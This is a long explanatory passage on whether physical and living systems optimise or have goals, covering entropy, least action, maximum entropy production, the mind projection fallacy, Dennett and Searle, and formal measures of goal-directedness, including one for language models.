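The *entropy* of a thing measures how many microscopic arrangements of its particles would look the same to us. Tyler pointed out that the laws of motion for single molecules work equally well in reverse, so they don't explain by themselves why water runs downhill and never uphill. Entropy explains the direction. A kilogram of water that falls 100 metres loses about 981 joules of energy, enough to warm it by about a quarter of a degree. Spreading that energy among the molecules multiplies the number of possible arrangements by a number with about 10²³ digits. The water could in principle cool by the same amount and rise back to where it started, but almost none of the arrangements lead to that.

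Tyler is right about the physics, but shadow doubted that it had anything to do with optimising. A steady rise in some quantity isn't enough to show optimisation, since a country's output may grow every year although nobody is optimising it. Shadow also complained that Tyler watched what happened and then supplied an objective to fit. A third reader, Perplexed, answered that biologists do much the same when they count offspring to find out which animals are fit. He didn't think this ruined the idea of fitness, because measurements from past generations help to predict the present one.

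"Water moves lower" passes that test, but "water seeks the lowest point" fails because water can settle in a mountain lake. In *[SEQ RERUN] Aiming at the Target*, another LessWrong discussion, one reader said that we would have evidence of optimisation if water, unlike Yudkowsky's rolling ball, steered round hollows. Someone replied that water might be optimising for sitting in hollows, which raises the problem of the arbitrary ranking again.

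One participant suggested watching a process in many different systems and keeping only the outcomes that it favours in all of them. The process optimises for what remains if that is narrow enough to let even someone who doesn't know the mechanism predict what will happen in a new system. This rule is sensible, and the participant accepted that it implies gravity optimises for something, though he thought gravity was not very good at it. Rising entropy is harder to classify. Flint doubts that it meets his definition, which requires a small set of target states, because nearly all possible states are high-entropy.

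### Moving the target

Perplexed thought that water lacks what he called *retargetability*, which natural selection and rational agents have. A process is retargetable if its end can change while its mechanism stays the same. If the environment changes, selection takes a population in a new direction, and if a person's tastes change, she chooses different things. Perplexed found it harder to imagine giving flowing water a new "downhill". But he said he might accept iron balls rolling on a table as an optimisation process if somebody could tune the result with magnets underneath.

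Suppose a magnet under the table is strong enough to overcome friction nearby. A ball released within its reach settles above it. If we slide the magnet 30 centimetres to the right, the ball settles 30 centimetres further right by the same mechanism. With two magnets, the ball may settle above the weaker one if it starts closer to that one. So the ball is retargetable, although it doesn't always end up where the pull is strongest.

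Tyler replied that water can do this too. Anyone who shapes the ground to match a function of one or two variables can pour water on it and see where it collects.

An old device called a Varignon frame can find the best site for a warehouse that serves three towns. The user drills a hole in a table for each town, passes a string through each hole, ties the strings together on top and hangs a weight from each one below, in proportion to how much that town needs. Apart from the effect of friction, the knot comes to rest where the total distance to the towns, weighted by need, is smallest. If one town needs more than the other two combined, the knot goes all the way to that town's hole. To solve a different problem, the user drills new holes or changes the weights, and gravity can pull the knot to an answer the user didn't know.

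A reader in the second discussion objected that natural selection is less flexible than Perplexed supposed, since it favours whatever genes spread in the environment and nobody can reprogram it to make paperclips. The reply was that its target changes when the environment does. Wade's experiments with flour beetles show how much an experimenter can change just by choosing which populations breed.

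Retargetability therefore doesn't separate water from natural selection as cleanly as Perplexed hoped. Systems differ in how much somebody has to alter to retarget them. We can retarget a thermostat by turning a dial, without altering the room, but to retarget a river we have to move the ground it runs over.

Tyler also complained that Perplexed had made up the requirement, and asked for a reference. A better objection is that retargetability concerns what else a process could have done. Suppose an engineer builds Flint's square-root program permanently into a chip. Nobody can now change its target, but it goes through the same steps. If those steps were optimisation in the program, they still are in the chip. Retargetability is therefore a poor test of whether something is an optimiser, though it is a good guide to how useful or dangerous an optimiser might be.

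### Four pins and a soap film

People sometimes cite soap films as proof that nature solves optimisation problems. Surface tension pulls a film tight, so its area shrinks until no small change would shrink it further. Suppose four pins, placed at the corners of a rectangle measuring 1.2 units by 1 unit, hold two glass plates slightly apart. If we dip the plates in soapy water and lift them out, the film between them looks from above like a network of lines joining the pins. The shorter the network, the smaller the film's area.

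| Network joining the four pins | Total length |
|---|---|
| Three sides of the rectangle | 3.20 |
| Both diagonals | 3.12 |
| Two three-way junctions, with a link parallel to the short sides | 3.08 |
| Two three-way junctions, with a link parallel to the long sides | 2.93 |

The film can come to rest in either of the last two networks. In both, three films meet at each junction at 120 degrees, so their pulls balance. To get from 3.08 to 2.93, the two junctions would have to merge into a cross, which would first stretch the film to at least 3.12. Surface tension opposes stretching, so the film stays at 3.08 unless something such as a puff of air disturbs it.

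*NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005) describes how the computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried this kind of experiment with glass plates and copper rods. The film usually formed the shortest network with three or four rods, but did worse with more. A road engineer with the same four towns could work out both lengths and build the shorter network. The film forms its network without working out any lengths, and that network need only be shorter than similar ones.

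### The principle of least action

Another principle seems to involve comparing whole routes. In the seventeenth century Pierre de Fermat proposed that light travelling between two points takes the quickest route. Physicists later found a similar principle for moving bodies. Tyler mentioned this principle, along with entropy, as a reason to think that the whole world optimises.

The *action* of a journey is the moving object's kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over every moment. Suppose someone throws a one-kilogram ball straight up at 10 metres per second. If we round gravity to 10 metres per second squared, the ball rises 5 metres and returns to the thrower's hand after 2 seconds. We can compare this flight with imaginary ones that also take 2 seconds and follow the same kind of curve, but reach different heights.

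| Peak height (metres) | Action (joule-seconds) |
|---|---|
| 3 | −28 |
| 4 | −32 |
| 5 | −33.3 |
| 6 | −32 |
| 7 | −28 |

The action of the real flight must be *stationary*, which means that a tiny change in the path makes almost no difference to it. The name "least action" is misleading because it suggests that the ball always follows the path with the least action, as if it had compared the alternatives and chosen one. Height is stationary in the same sense at the bottom of a valley, but also at the top of a hill and on a mountain pass.

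A marble rests at the bottom of a frictionless bowl. If it were pushed to one side, it would swing across and back in 2 seconds. Over 1.5 seconds, staying still has an action of zero. Drifting slowly up one side and back would have a lower action, because it would add more potential energy than kinetic. Jiggling rapidly would have a higher one. The marble stays still even though this path has neither the least action nor the greatest.

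Light doesn't always take the quickest route either. Suppose a round room 8 metres across has mirrored walls, with a lamp 3 metres left of the centre and an observer 3 metres right of it. Every route from the lamp to the observer with one bounce is between 8 and 10 metres long. The light that bounces off the wall at a point equally far from both travels 10 metres, the longest of these routes.

The ball doesn't need any information about where it will land. If we divide its flight into half-second steps, the requirement of stationary action becomes a rule for getting each height from the two before it:

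next height = 2 × present height − previous height − 2.5

The ball starts at 0 and is at 3.75 metres after half a second. The rule then gives 5, 3.75 and 0 metres for the next three half-second steps. This is Newton's law of motion in steps, and in the limit of ever shorter steps the two descriptions agree exactly. A physicist specifies where the ball starts and finishes when using the principle of least action, and where it starts and how fast it is going when using Newton's law.

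Philosophers and physicists have argued for almost three centuries about whether the principle of least action is teleological. Pierre Louis Maupertuis, who announced a version of it in the 1740s, took nature's economy as evidence of God. In a 1937 lecture, Max Planck compared particles of light to intelligent beings that pick the fastest way to their goal, and he connected this with the old idea of a final cause. But he added that within physics, the descriptions in terms of final causes and ordinary causes are different mathematical forms of the same facts, so asking which is closer to the truth is futile.

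A defender of teleology could reverse Planck's point and ask why the step-by-step description should count as the real explanation. Paul Schoemaker, in *The Quest for Optimality* (1991), thought that every optimality principle needs an explanation of the process behind it, and asked whether optimality belongs to nature or to the way scientists think. Quantum mechanics supplies such a process for least action. In Richard Feynman's version, every possible path contributes to the result. The contributions of paths close to the stationary one reinforce each other and the rest largely cancel out, without any ranking of the paths.

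A simpler reason to deny that the landing place is the ball's goal is that the ball doesn't correct its course if a gust of wind pushes it aside. It follows a new path of stationary action and lands somewhere else. It also fails Sehon's test, because if the thrower had moved her hand, the ball would not have gone to the hand's new position. The physicist chose the end point for the calculation.

The principle of least action doesn't explain why a river settles, either. In its basic form it applies to systems without friction, where a marble would roll back and forth in its bowl forever. Marbles and rivers settle because friction turns their motion into heat, so Tyler's case that water optimises has to rest on entropy.

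### Maximum entropy production

The second law of thermodynamics is that the total entropy of an isolated system doesn't fall, apart from tiny fluctuations. It doesn't determine how fast entropy rises. Tyler relied on a stronger idea, the principle of *maximum entropy production*. Curry (2012), in *Nonequilibrium thermodynamics and maximum entropy production in the Earth system*, reproduces a summary of it by the Earth scientist Axel Kleidon. According to the principle, systems move towards steady states in which they produce entropy at the highest rate possible under constraints such as the amount of sunlight that arrives. In a steady state, heat or matter keeps flowing but conditions stay the same.

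A hypothetical planet has a warm half and a cold half of equal area. Sunlight supplies 300 watts per square metre to the warm half and 180 to the cold half. Each half radiates 210 watts per square metre at 0°C and 2 more for every degree above that. Winds and currents carry heat from the warm half to the cold one. This transfer produces entropy equal to the heat divided by the cold half's temperature, minus the heat divided by the warm half's temperature, with both temperatures in kelvins.

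| Heat carried (watts per m²) | Warm half (°C) | Cold half (°C) | Entropy production (milliwatts per m² per kelvin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | −15 | 0 |
| 10 | 40 | −10 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 35 | −5 | 9.7 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 10.9 |
| 40 | 25 | 5 | 9.7 |
| 50 | 20 | 10 | 6.0 |
| 60 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The flow produces no entropy if no heat flows, or if so much flows that both halves are at the same temperature. The second law permits every row of the table, while the principle of maximum entropy production picks out the fourth. So Tyler was right that they are different ideas and that the principle is much more informative than the law.

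In 1975 the climate scientist Garth Paltridge made a more detailed calculation of this kind, dividing the Earth into zones of latitude, and got temperatures and cloud cover close to the real ones. The result was impressive because his model included nothing about how winds work, but critics saw that omission as a weakness. A planet's rotation affects how much heat its winds carry towards the poles, yet the table would be the same however fast the planet turned.

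It is also unclear what counts as a constraint. The Earth reflects about 30 per cent of the sunlight that reaches it. By a rough calculation, the Earth would produce about 30 per cent more entropy if it absorbed all that sunlight. A defender of the principle can reply that the Earth's reflectiveness is a constraint, but must then explain why reflectiveness is fixed in advance while the flow of heat is free to vary, even though clouds affect both.

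Some systems instead minimise entropy production. When a current of 3 amps divides between two wires with resistances of 1 and 2 ohms, 2 amps flow through the first and 1 amp through the second, which produces 6 watts of heat. An even split would produce 6.75 watts, and sending everything through the first wire would produce 9. At a fixed temperature, more heat means more entropy, so the current divides in the way that produces the least entropy. Ilya Prigogine proved a general theorem of minimum entropy production for systems close to equilibrium. The maximum and minimum principles need not contradict each other, because they hold different things fixed, but it is not true in general that physical processes maximise entropy production.

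### Dewar's derivation

The physicist Roderick Dewar tried to derive the principle in papers from 2003 and 2005, which Tyler cited. He started from Edwin Jaynes's method for reasoning from incomplete information. If all we know about a die is that its average score over many throws is 4.5, instead of the usual 3.5, Jaynes recommended the most spread-out probabilities that fit this average. They rise from about 5 per cent for a one to 35 per cent for a six. To find them, we maximise −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of each face. This quantity is also called entropy, but it measures our uncertainty about the die.

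Dewar applied the method to the possible microscopic histories of a system, with the known flows and conservation laws as constraints. He found that histories that produced more entropy were more probable, and argued from this that we should expect to see the steady state with the highest entropy production.

In 2007 the physicists Geoffrey Grinstein and Ralph Linsker reported that an error invalidated the 2005 derivation for systems far from equilibrium, which include most of the interesting ones. In 2012 John Ross, Alexandru Corlan and Stefan Müller used simple chemical and physical systems as counterexamples to several published claims, and concluded that predictions based on such principles have no sound scientific foundation. Some researchers still use the principle to estimate flows of heat or matter that they can't model in detail, but nobody has established it as a general law.

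By then Dewar had changed his view. Dewar (2009), in *Maximum Entropy Production as an Inference Algorithm*, tentatively suggests that the principle is a form of Jaynes's method, which "passively translates physical assumptions into macroscopic predictions", rather than a physical principle. If a prediction is wrong, the assumptions are at fault, so the principle can't be refuted. For the same reason, a successful prediction no longer supports any claim about what nature maximises. If Dewar is right, the person reasoning about the atmosphere maximises something and the atmosphere itself does not, as with the die.

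### From tendency to purpose

Tyler drew larger conclusions from the principle in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay *In Praise of Boredom*, published on 18 January 2009 according to MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom*. At least some of the comments date from 2011 or later, since Tyler cites a book from that year. Yudkowsky had argued that human boredom is worth preserving, and contrasted it with a machine that makes paperclips for ever by the best method it has. Tyler commented that our civilisation maximises entropy, and that this hardly seemed much more interesting than paperclips.

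A reader called Ghatanathoah replied that "maximise" can mean either that intelligent beings designed something to increase a quantity greatly, or that a thing has a statistical tendency to do so. Civilisation might maximise entropy in the second sense, but it doesn't follow that anyone is trying to, or should. He imagined aliens who offer to blow up a distant star, which would produce an enormous amount of entropy, if someone tortures fifty children. Anyone who refuses the offer cares about something else more than entropy.

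Tyler answered that Ghatanathoah had confused maximum entropy production with the second law, and that "maximise" doesn't mean "increase". He also denied making a moral claim. He said he was describing how ecosystems behave, and meant that a process with a simple target can produce very complicated things, such as space travel.

Tyler's first complaint was fair, since Ghatanathoah had treated the principle as just a tendency for entropy to rise. But correcting this doesn't make the inference valid. Even if the Earth produced entropy at the highest possible rate, that would only be an outcome, and nobody's aims would follow from it. Tyler's denial that he was making a moral claim is harder to assess. His original remark was about what is interesting, which is already a value judgement, but nothing he said about entropy committed him to approving of the aliens' bargain.

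Carl Shulman made a different objection in the same debate. Almost anything anyone does increases entropy, so calling entropy nature's *utility function* (an objective function that represents an agent's preferences) is like crediting falling objects with a preference for large masses. He also argued that herbivores keep grassland cropped, which reduces photosynthesis and so, in the short run, entropy production. And we can't use the principle to predict whether our descendants would use up the solar system's resources quickly, or slowly in order to live longer. Tyler replied that herbivores had eventually led to oil drilling and nuclear power, and that the principle is statistical. If a fall in entropy production counts as preparation for a later rise, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the principle.

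Ghatanathoah noticed that, given the same facts, we could equally say that life tries to do the opposite and minimise entropy locally. A living thing keeps its own entropy low by building and repairing complicated structures, and exports entropy to its surroundings.

Tyler presents a fuller case in *God's Utility Function*. The title comes from Richard Dawkins, who asked what an engineer who designed living things would have been trying to maximise, and answered that it was DNA's survival. Tyler prefers entropy production because it applies to flames and crystals as well as animals. He argues that when a system seems to maximise two quantities, the expected utility theorem lets us look for a single true one. But that theorem is about an agent whose preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions. It doesn't show that a forest has preferences, or that the most general description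 of a forest reveals what it wants.

Tyler himself describes Dewar's mechanism as totally blind to the future, and notes that animals store fat for later shortages. Storing fat delays the production of entropy that the animal could produce today. Tyler treats Dewar's principle as the special case for systems without brains, and so concedes that animal behaviour depends on something the principle leaves out.

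Tyler also compared talk of life's purpose with the statement that a nose is for smelling. On the selected-effect account, the statement about noses is literally true, but entropy production lacks the history of selection that the account requires. Trees that caught more light grew better and left more seedlings, and they also turned more sunlight into waste heat. But a tree that grew as much and made as many seeds with less waste heat would have done at least as well, so the waste heat is a by-product, like the weight of the polar bear's coat.

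Eric Schneider and Dorion Sagan titled one of their books on thermodynamics *The Purpose of Life* (2011). The book description that Tyler reproduces equates life's purpose with its function in a universe driven by energy. Living things may well have that function in Cummins's sense, since they help explain how the Earth turns sunlight into heat. Clouds have a function in that sense too. Ghatanathoah complained that readers who pick up a book about the purpose of life want to know how to live, which they can't learn from a function of this kind.

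## Whether goals are in the system or in the observer

Tim Tyler concluded that rivers and forests maximise entropy. His critics thought he was reading the maximising into them. They suspected him of what the physicist Edwin Jaynes, whose method Dewar applied to the atmosphere, called the mind projection fallacy.

### The mind projection fallacy

The *mind projection fallacy* is the mistake of treating something in one's own thinking as a property of the thing one is thinking about. Jaynes (1990), in *Probability Theory as Logic*, describes two forms of it: taking something one has imagined for a real property of nature, and concluding from one's own ignorance of something that it is undetermined in nature. Jaynes thought the oldest example was belief in gods who control the weather and the sea. People who knew no physics but were aware of their own will asked who, rather than what, was causing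 a storm.

His main example was probability. Suppose an urn contains one red ball and one white one. Someone draws a ball, hides it, and then draws the other. Before we see either, the probability that the hidden ball is red is one half. If we then see that the second ball is white, the probability rises to 1, although drawing the second ball did nothing to the hidden one.

Jaynes also analysed events that happen at random times, such as the clicks of a Geiger counter. If the counter averages one click every five seconds, we should expect two clicks in the first ten seconds. But if we learn that there were eight in the first twenty seconds, we should expect four in the first ten, whatever the average rate. The later clicks can't have affected the earlier ones, and only our information changed, so Jaynes concluded that the probability described our information and not the counter. Many physicists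 would reply that a radioactive atom also has a real chance of decaying, which doesn't depend on what anyone knows. Jaynes rejected this view, but his argument about the urn doesn't require physicists to give it up.

Yudkowsky gives a simpler example in *Probability is in the Mind*, from Read the Sequences. An artist draws an alien monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist has assumed that her attractiveness belongs to her alone, but it also depends on who is looking, and an alien probably wouldn't find her attractive.

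Someone commits the fallacy when he presents a goal as a property of a thing, although the goal exists only in a way of thinking about that thing. He commits it if he says "The river wants to reach the sea" and means it literally. He doesn't commit it by saying "The thermostat's target is 20 degrees", at least if he means that the dial is set to 20, because the dial would be at 20 even if nobody had looked. A biologist who says that a honeybee wants something, as shorthand for a claim about selection, doesn't commit the fallacy either, because she isn't claiming that the bee has a desire.

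People can also make the opposite mistake. Jaynes pointed out that no experiment could show that an event has no cause, only that nobody found one. Similarly, someone who concludes that an animal isn't after anything because he can't think what it might be after is treating his own ignorance as a fact about the animal.

### Fighting triangles and hurried scientists

Psychologists have good evidence that people see purposes where there are none. In *A Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) describe a short film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They made it by shifting cardboard shapes slightly between exposures. According to Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism*, 33 of 34 viewers described the film in terms that went beyond geometry. Nearly all of them saw the triangles fight, and most said that the big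 triangle was locked in a house. The remaining viewer wrote about a large solid triangle entering a rectangle.

The viewers were wrong to see purposes in the triangles, which were pieces of cardboard, but there were purposes behind the movement, because two psychologists had arranged it to suggest a story. A film of shapes moving at random would better test whether people see purposes in everything. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* also points out that many researchers have kept using the original film, so much of the later evidence comes from one short film.

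In a study that the psychologist Deborah Kelemen published with Evelyn Rosset in 2009, university students judged whether explanations such as "The sun makes light so that plants can photosynthesise" were true. Students who had to answer quickly accepted more of the false purpose-based explanations than students with no time limit.

In 2013 Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston reported the same effect in professional physical scientists. The hurried scientists still did well on sentences that had nothing to do with purpose, so haste had not simply made them careless. Kelemen interprets this as evidence that purpose is the mind's default explanation, which scientific training suppresses but doesn't remove.

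A hurried reader may also take "so that" to mean "with the result that". Trees do produce oxygen, and animals do breathe it, so "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" can seem true at a glance. These studies therefore show that people do tend to accept explanations by purpose, though they resist this tendency better when they have time to think.

A bias towards seeing purpose does not show that every attribution of purpose is false. Suppose someone hears 100 rustles in long grass, 20 caused by animals and 80 by the wind. He attributes all 20 of the animal rustles and 40 of the wind rustles to animals. He is wrong in 40 of those 60 cases but right in the other 20. To tell them apart, he needs a second test, such as whether the rustling continues when the air is still.

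The bias does weaken intuitions as evidence about what has goals. Philosophers who define goals usually start from a list of things that obviously have them and check their definitions against it. If people are inclined to see goals everywhere, the feeling that a tadpole obviously has one is weak evidence that it does. The bias equally weakens appeals to what "we" are comfortable calling an agent, if "we" are also inclined to see triangles as fighting.

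### Dennett's patterns

Heider and Simmel had to use a few words normally used for people to describe their own film, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based a theory of belief and desire on this kind of fact.

We take the *intentional stance* when we predict what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them, and the *physical stance* when we predict it from what it is made of and the laws of physics. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. If a man telephoned his broker and ordered 500 shares, the Martians could foresee each vibration of his lips. But unless they also saw him as wanting the shares, they would miss a real fact about the man and the stock market, that a letter or a different sentence would have had the same effect.

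In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett tried to say what they would have missed. He counts a pattern as real if somebody could use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. For example, a picture might have 900 dots in regular black and white stripes, except for nine dots the printer got wrong. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but a short sentence can state the rule for the stripes, and the positions of the nine errors take only about 90 bits. If half the dots were wrong at random, listing the errors would take as much space as listing the dots, and there would be no pattern.

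Dennett thinks beliefs and goals are real patterns in behaviour, just as the stripes are in the picture whether or not anyone notices them. But he accepts that two observers may find different patterns in the same behaviour, perhaps one simpler and the other with fewer errors, and he thinks no further fact settles which is right. He also denies that there is a sharp line between really having a goal and behaving as if one had it.

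### Searle's thirsty lawn

The philosopher John Searle thought this line was the most important one to draw. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he contrasted "I am thirsty" with "My lawn is thirsty". A person who says the first literally has a desire to drink, which Searle called *intrinsic* intentionality because it doesn't depend on what anyone else thinks. The lawn only behaves in some ways as if it had such a desire. Searle called this *as-if* intentionality and held that it isn't a kind of intentionality at all.

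He argued that without this distinction everything would have a mind. Water running downhill, for example, behaves as if it were trying to reach the bottom and cleverly picking the line of least resistance, so it would count as really trying. He treated the turning of a plant's leaves similarly. Once we know that hormones cause the turning and that selection favoured it, he thought, adding that the leaves turn "in order to catch the light" explains nothing more.

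Dennett's test gives the right answer about water, though. Anyone who assumes that water wants to reach the bottom will wrongly expect it to find a way out of a mountain lake, whereas the slope is enough to predict both the river and the lake. The intentional stance doesn't improve these predictions, so Dennett doesn't have to say that water has goals. The stance does help with a chess program, because opponents who can't follow its calculations can assume that it wants to win and predict that it will take an undefended queen.

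Searle would answer that the chess program doesn't want the queen, however well we predict its moves by assuming that it does, because it isn't conscious. This is a fair point about feeling, since successful prediction doesn't make a system feel anything, but it makes it very hard to investigate whether an animal really has goals. Okasha observes that if one behaviour comes from real intentions and another looks exactly as if it does, then by definition no behavioural experiment can tell them apart. He adds that Dennett could be right that there is no sharp line even though some cases are clear, just as there is no exact temperature at which water becomes hot, but boiling water is hot and ice isn't.

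### Okasha's projectivism

Okasha suspects that the processes called goal-directed share only the reaction they provoke in onlookers, who are reminded of someone pursuing an aim, or of something designed by someone with an aim. Ernst Mayr and Ernest Nagel disagreed about nearly everything else, but both assumed that they already knew which processes were goal-directed and needed only the right definition. Okasha doubts this. General biologists rarely use the term "goal-directed", though neuroscientists and psychologists do.

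His suggestion is a form of *projectivism*, the view that people project goals onto the living world rather than find them there. Okasha distinguishes two versions. A strict projectivist would remove talk of goals from science. A more tolerant one would keep it as a way of finding good hypotheses, while denying that it is literally true.

Projectivism about the category "goal-directed" doesn't imply that we project everything we say about the systems we put in it. Gardeners call a dandelion a weed because they don't want it, and botanists have no use for that category, but the dandelion still has a long taproot. Similarly, people may have made up the category "goal-directed" for their own reasons, but a particular salmon still carries a stored smell that it steers by. We have to study salmon to find that out, and whether their behaviour belongs in the same category as a tadpole's growth makes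 no difference.

### Everything maximises something

Dennett's test also answers a problem for every attempt to define goals by what a thing maximises, which is that even a rock lying still maximises some function. One such function gives a score of 1 to any history of the world in which the rock does exactly what it in fact does, and 0 to every other history. The rock always scores 1, the highest score available.

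Katja Grace (2021) discusses a version of this argument that she attributes to the researcher Rohin Shah. His example is a creature that twitches on the ground. We can always say that it wants to make exactly these twitches in exactly these circumstances. Jackie likewise maximises a function that gives 1 for each step she actually takes to the kitchen. So everything trivially maximises *some* function, whether or not it has a mind.

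The usual reply is that attributing a goal to a system has content only if it predicts the system's behaviour better, or more briefly, than some rival description. The rock's function fails this test because nobody can write it down without already knowing what the rock will do, so it predicts nothing, and "the rock stays where it is" is much shorter. "Jackie wants a drink" is also short, but it predicts that she will go to the tap if the fridge is empty. Yudkowsky gives this kind of reply when he requires a ranking to shorten the total description, and Friedman in effect did the same when he defended his leaves example.

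Grace instead replies by looking inside the system. She imagines a robot assistant that agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week. It then pays $7 for a version that adds morning classes, and finally saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for less than it could have had for $5. From outside, we could say that it enjoys agreeing to things. But if the robot actually contains preferences for better memberships and for keeping money, and weighs them inconsistently from one offer to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards. If it can notice this and correct itself, it will behave differently in future.

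She makes the same point about groups. Two couples are in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off when the argument ends. So describing what each couple wants does more than redescribe what their car is doing.

*Interpreting Systems as Solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) turns the look inside into a formal requirement. (A POMDP is a standard mathematical model of a decision-maker that can see only part of its situation.) If we interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs, those beliefs must change as the rules of probability require when the machine receives new evidence. Suppose we interpret one state as the belief that there is an even chance of cheese on the left. The machine then picks up a smell that is four times as likely if the cheese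 is on the left as if it isn't, so the chance should now be 80 per cent. If the machine moves to a state that we had interpreted as a belief of 30 per cent, our interpretation is inconsistent and we have to drop it.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) develops a related approach that uses only outward behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) accepts that there are usually many ways to interpret a system as an agent, and questions whether agents can be told apart from everything else even in principle.

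### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison with a rival description into a calculation. They call something a *device* if we describe it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* if we describe it by a goal that it pursues. Any system can be described in both ways. The question is which description makes the observed behaviour more probable. If both start out equally likely, then

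probability of being an agent = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

where *A* is the probability of the behaviour on the agent description, averaged over all the goals considered, and *D* is its probability on the device description, averaged over all the rules considered.

Three examples from Dennett illustrate the idea. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, and saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that suggests moves. It plays well even without searching ahead, and a full description of its rule would be an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short.

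Orseau and colleagues then tried the calculation on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. In one description, the triangle was an agent whose goal could be to reach any one of the balloons. In the other, it was a device that chose each move based on what was in front of it and which way it had last moved. Both allowed for occasional mistakes.

| What the triangle did | Better description | How many times more probable |
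|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 900 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 100,000 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 |

The third result is surprising because the triangle took nearly twice as many steps as it needed. But that balloon was hard to reach, and a simple rule would have been even less likely to get the triangle there.

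In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned round before reaching it, and went to a different one. Orseau and colleagues did two calculations on this same path. The result strongly favoured the device description when they considered only agents that keep a single goal, but strongly favoured the agent description when they allowed for agents that sometimes switch goals.

The result also depends on which goals are on the list. When the triangle followed the walls, the result strongly favoured a device. But "stay near a wall" wasn't on the list, so the calculation compared a rule about walls with four goals about balloons. Adding that goal might change the result. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result is subjective, since it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. They warn that under one version of their method everything may look like an agent, and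 suggest a larger penalty for complicated goals to correct this.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, describe the intentional stance as roughly the claim that there is no observer-independent truth about whether something is a goal-directed agent. The calculation supports a more limited conclusion. Which description comes out most probable depends on which ones the observer compares, but two observers who agree on the descriptions and their starting probabilities must get the same answer, and the theory they prefer doesn't change how the triangle moves.

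### A mouse and some cheese

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a score instead of a choice between two categories. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse can see where the cheese is and moves one way or the other. To measure how strongly it is directed at the cheese, we do the following:

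1. Assume that the mouse wants the cheese, but leave open how good it is at getting it.
2. For each level of success, work out the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so as to assume nothing else about the mouse.
3. Pick the level that best predicts what the mouse does.
4. Compare this prediction with a blind guess.

The score is the average, over the mouse's moves, of

log₂(probability that the assumed goal gives to the move) − log₂(1 / number of possible moves)

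If the mouse heads for the cheese 90 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.9 and the other a probability of 0.1. The average of the first term is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, which is about −0.47. A blind guess between two moves gives −1, so the difference is about 0.53 bits.

| How often the mouse heads for the cheese | Score (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
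| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |
| 0% | 1 |

The last row is correct because a mouse that always runs away from the cheese is as predictable from the cheese's location as one that always runs to it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative when the mouse does worse than chance, but they leave out the sign for simplicity.

A rock in the mouse's place scores 0. It has only one possible "move", so a blind guess is always right, and attributing a goal to the rock can't improve the prediction. More generally, MacDermott and colleagues prove that nothing can score above 0 for a goal it cannot affect.

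The twitching creature is a harder case. If the goal can be about the creature's own movements, then any creature that always does the same thing in the same circumstances gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing goals about something else, such as where the creature ends up. They admit that the results depend heavily on this choice. A strongly goal-directed animal may score close to 0 if we measure the wrong things, so they treat the score as evidence from a particular set of measurements. A low score doesn't prove that there is no goal.

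The marble in the bowl shows a different weakness in the measure. The marble can be to the left or the right of the lowest point, and it can roll left or right. If we treat its direction as a decision and the lowest point as its goal, it always rolls towards its goal and scores the full 1 bit, like the perfect mouse. The measure compares the goal only with a blind guess, not with the slope of the bowl, which predicts the marble's direction equally well and also predicts its speed. Orseau and colleagues' older method includes a rival explanation without goals, so it is better on this point.

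MacDermott and colleagues also tried their measure on a simulated creature that crosses a windy grid to a goal square without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the creature's score for that goal fell, because more ways of behaving counted as success and success was therefore weaker evidence of trying. But the score stayed high when they searched for the goal that best fitted the creature's behaviour. The creature always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal that covered only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the goal it had been given. Someone observing the thermostat that was set to 20 degrees but settled at 18 could similarly mistake 18 for its setting.

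Correcting such errors requires changing the circumstances. If the nearest squares no longer counted, the creature would presumably go to the others. MacDermott and colleagues think that tests of this kind, or examining the mechanism, might separate true goals from ones that only happen to fit the behaviour, but their measure uses neither.

### Having a goal and using one's abilities

A mouse may fail to reach the cheese because it doesn't want it or because it can't find it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two in language models, the programs behind chatbots. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities for a given goal:

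goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with those abilities − random result)

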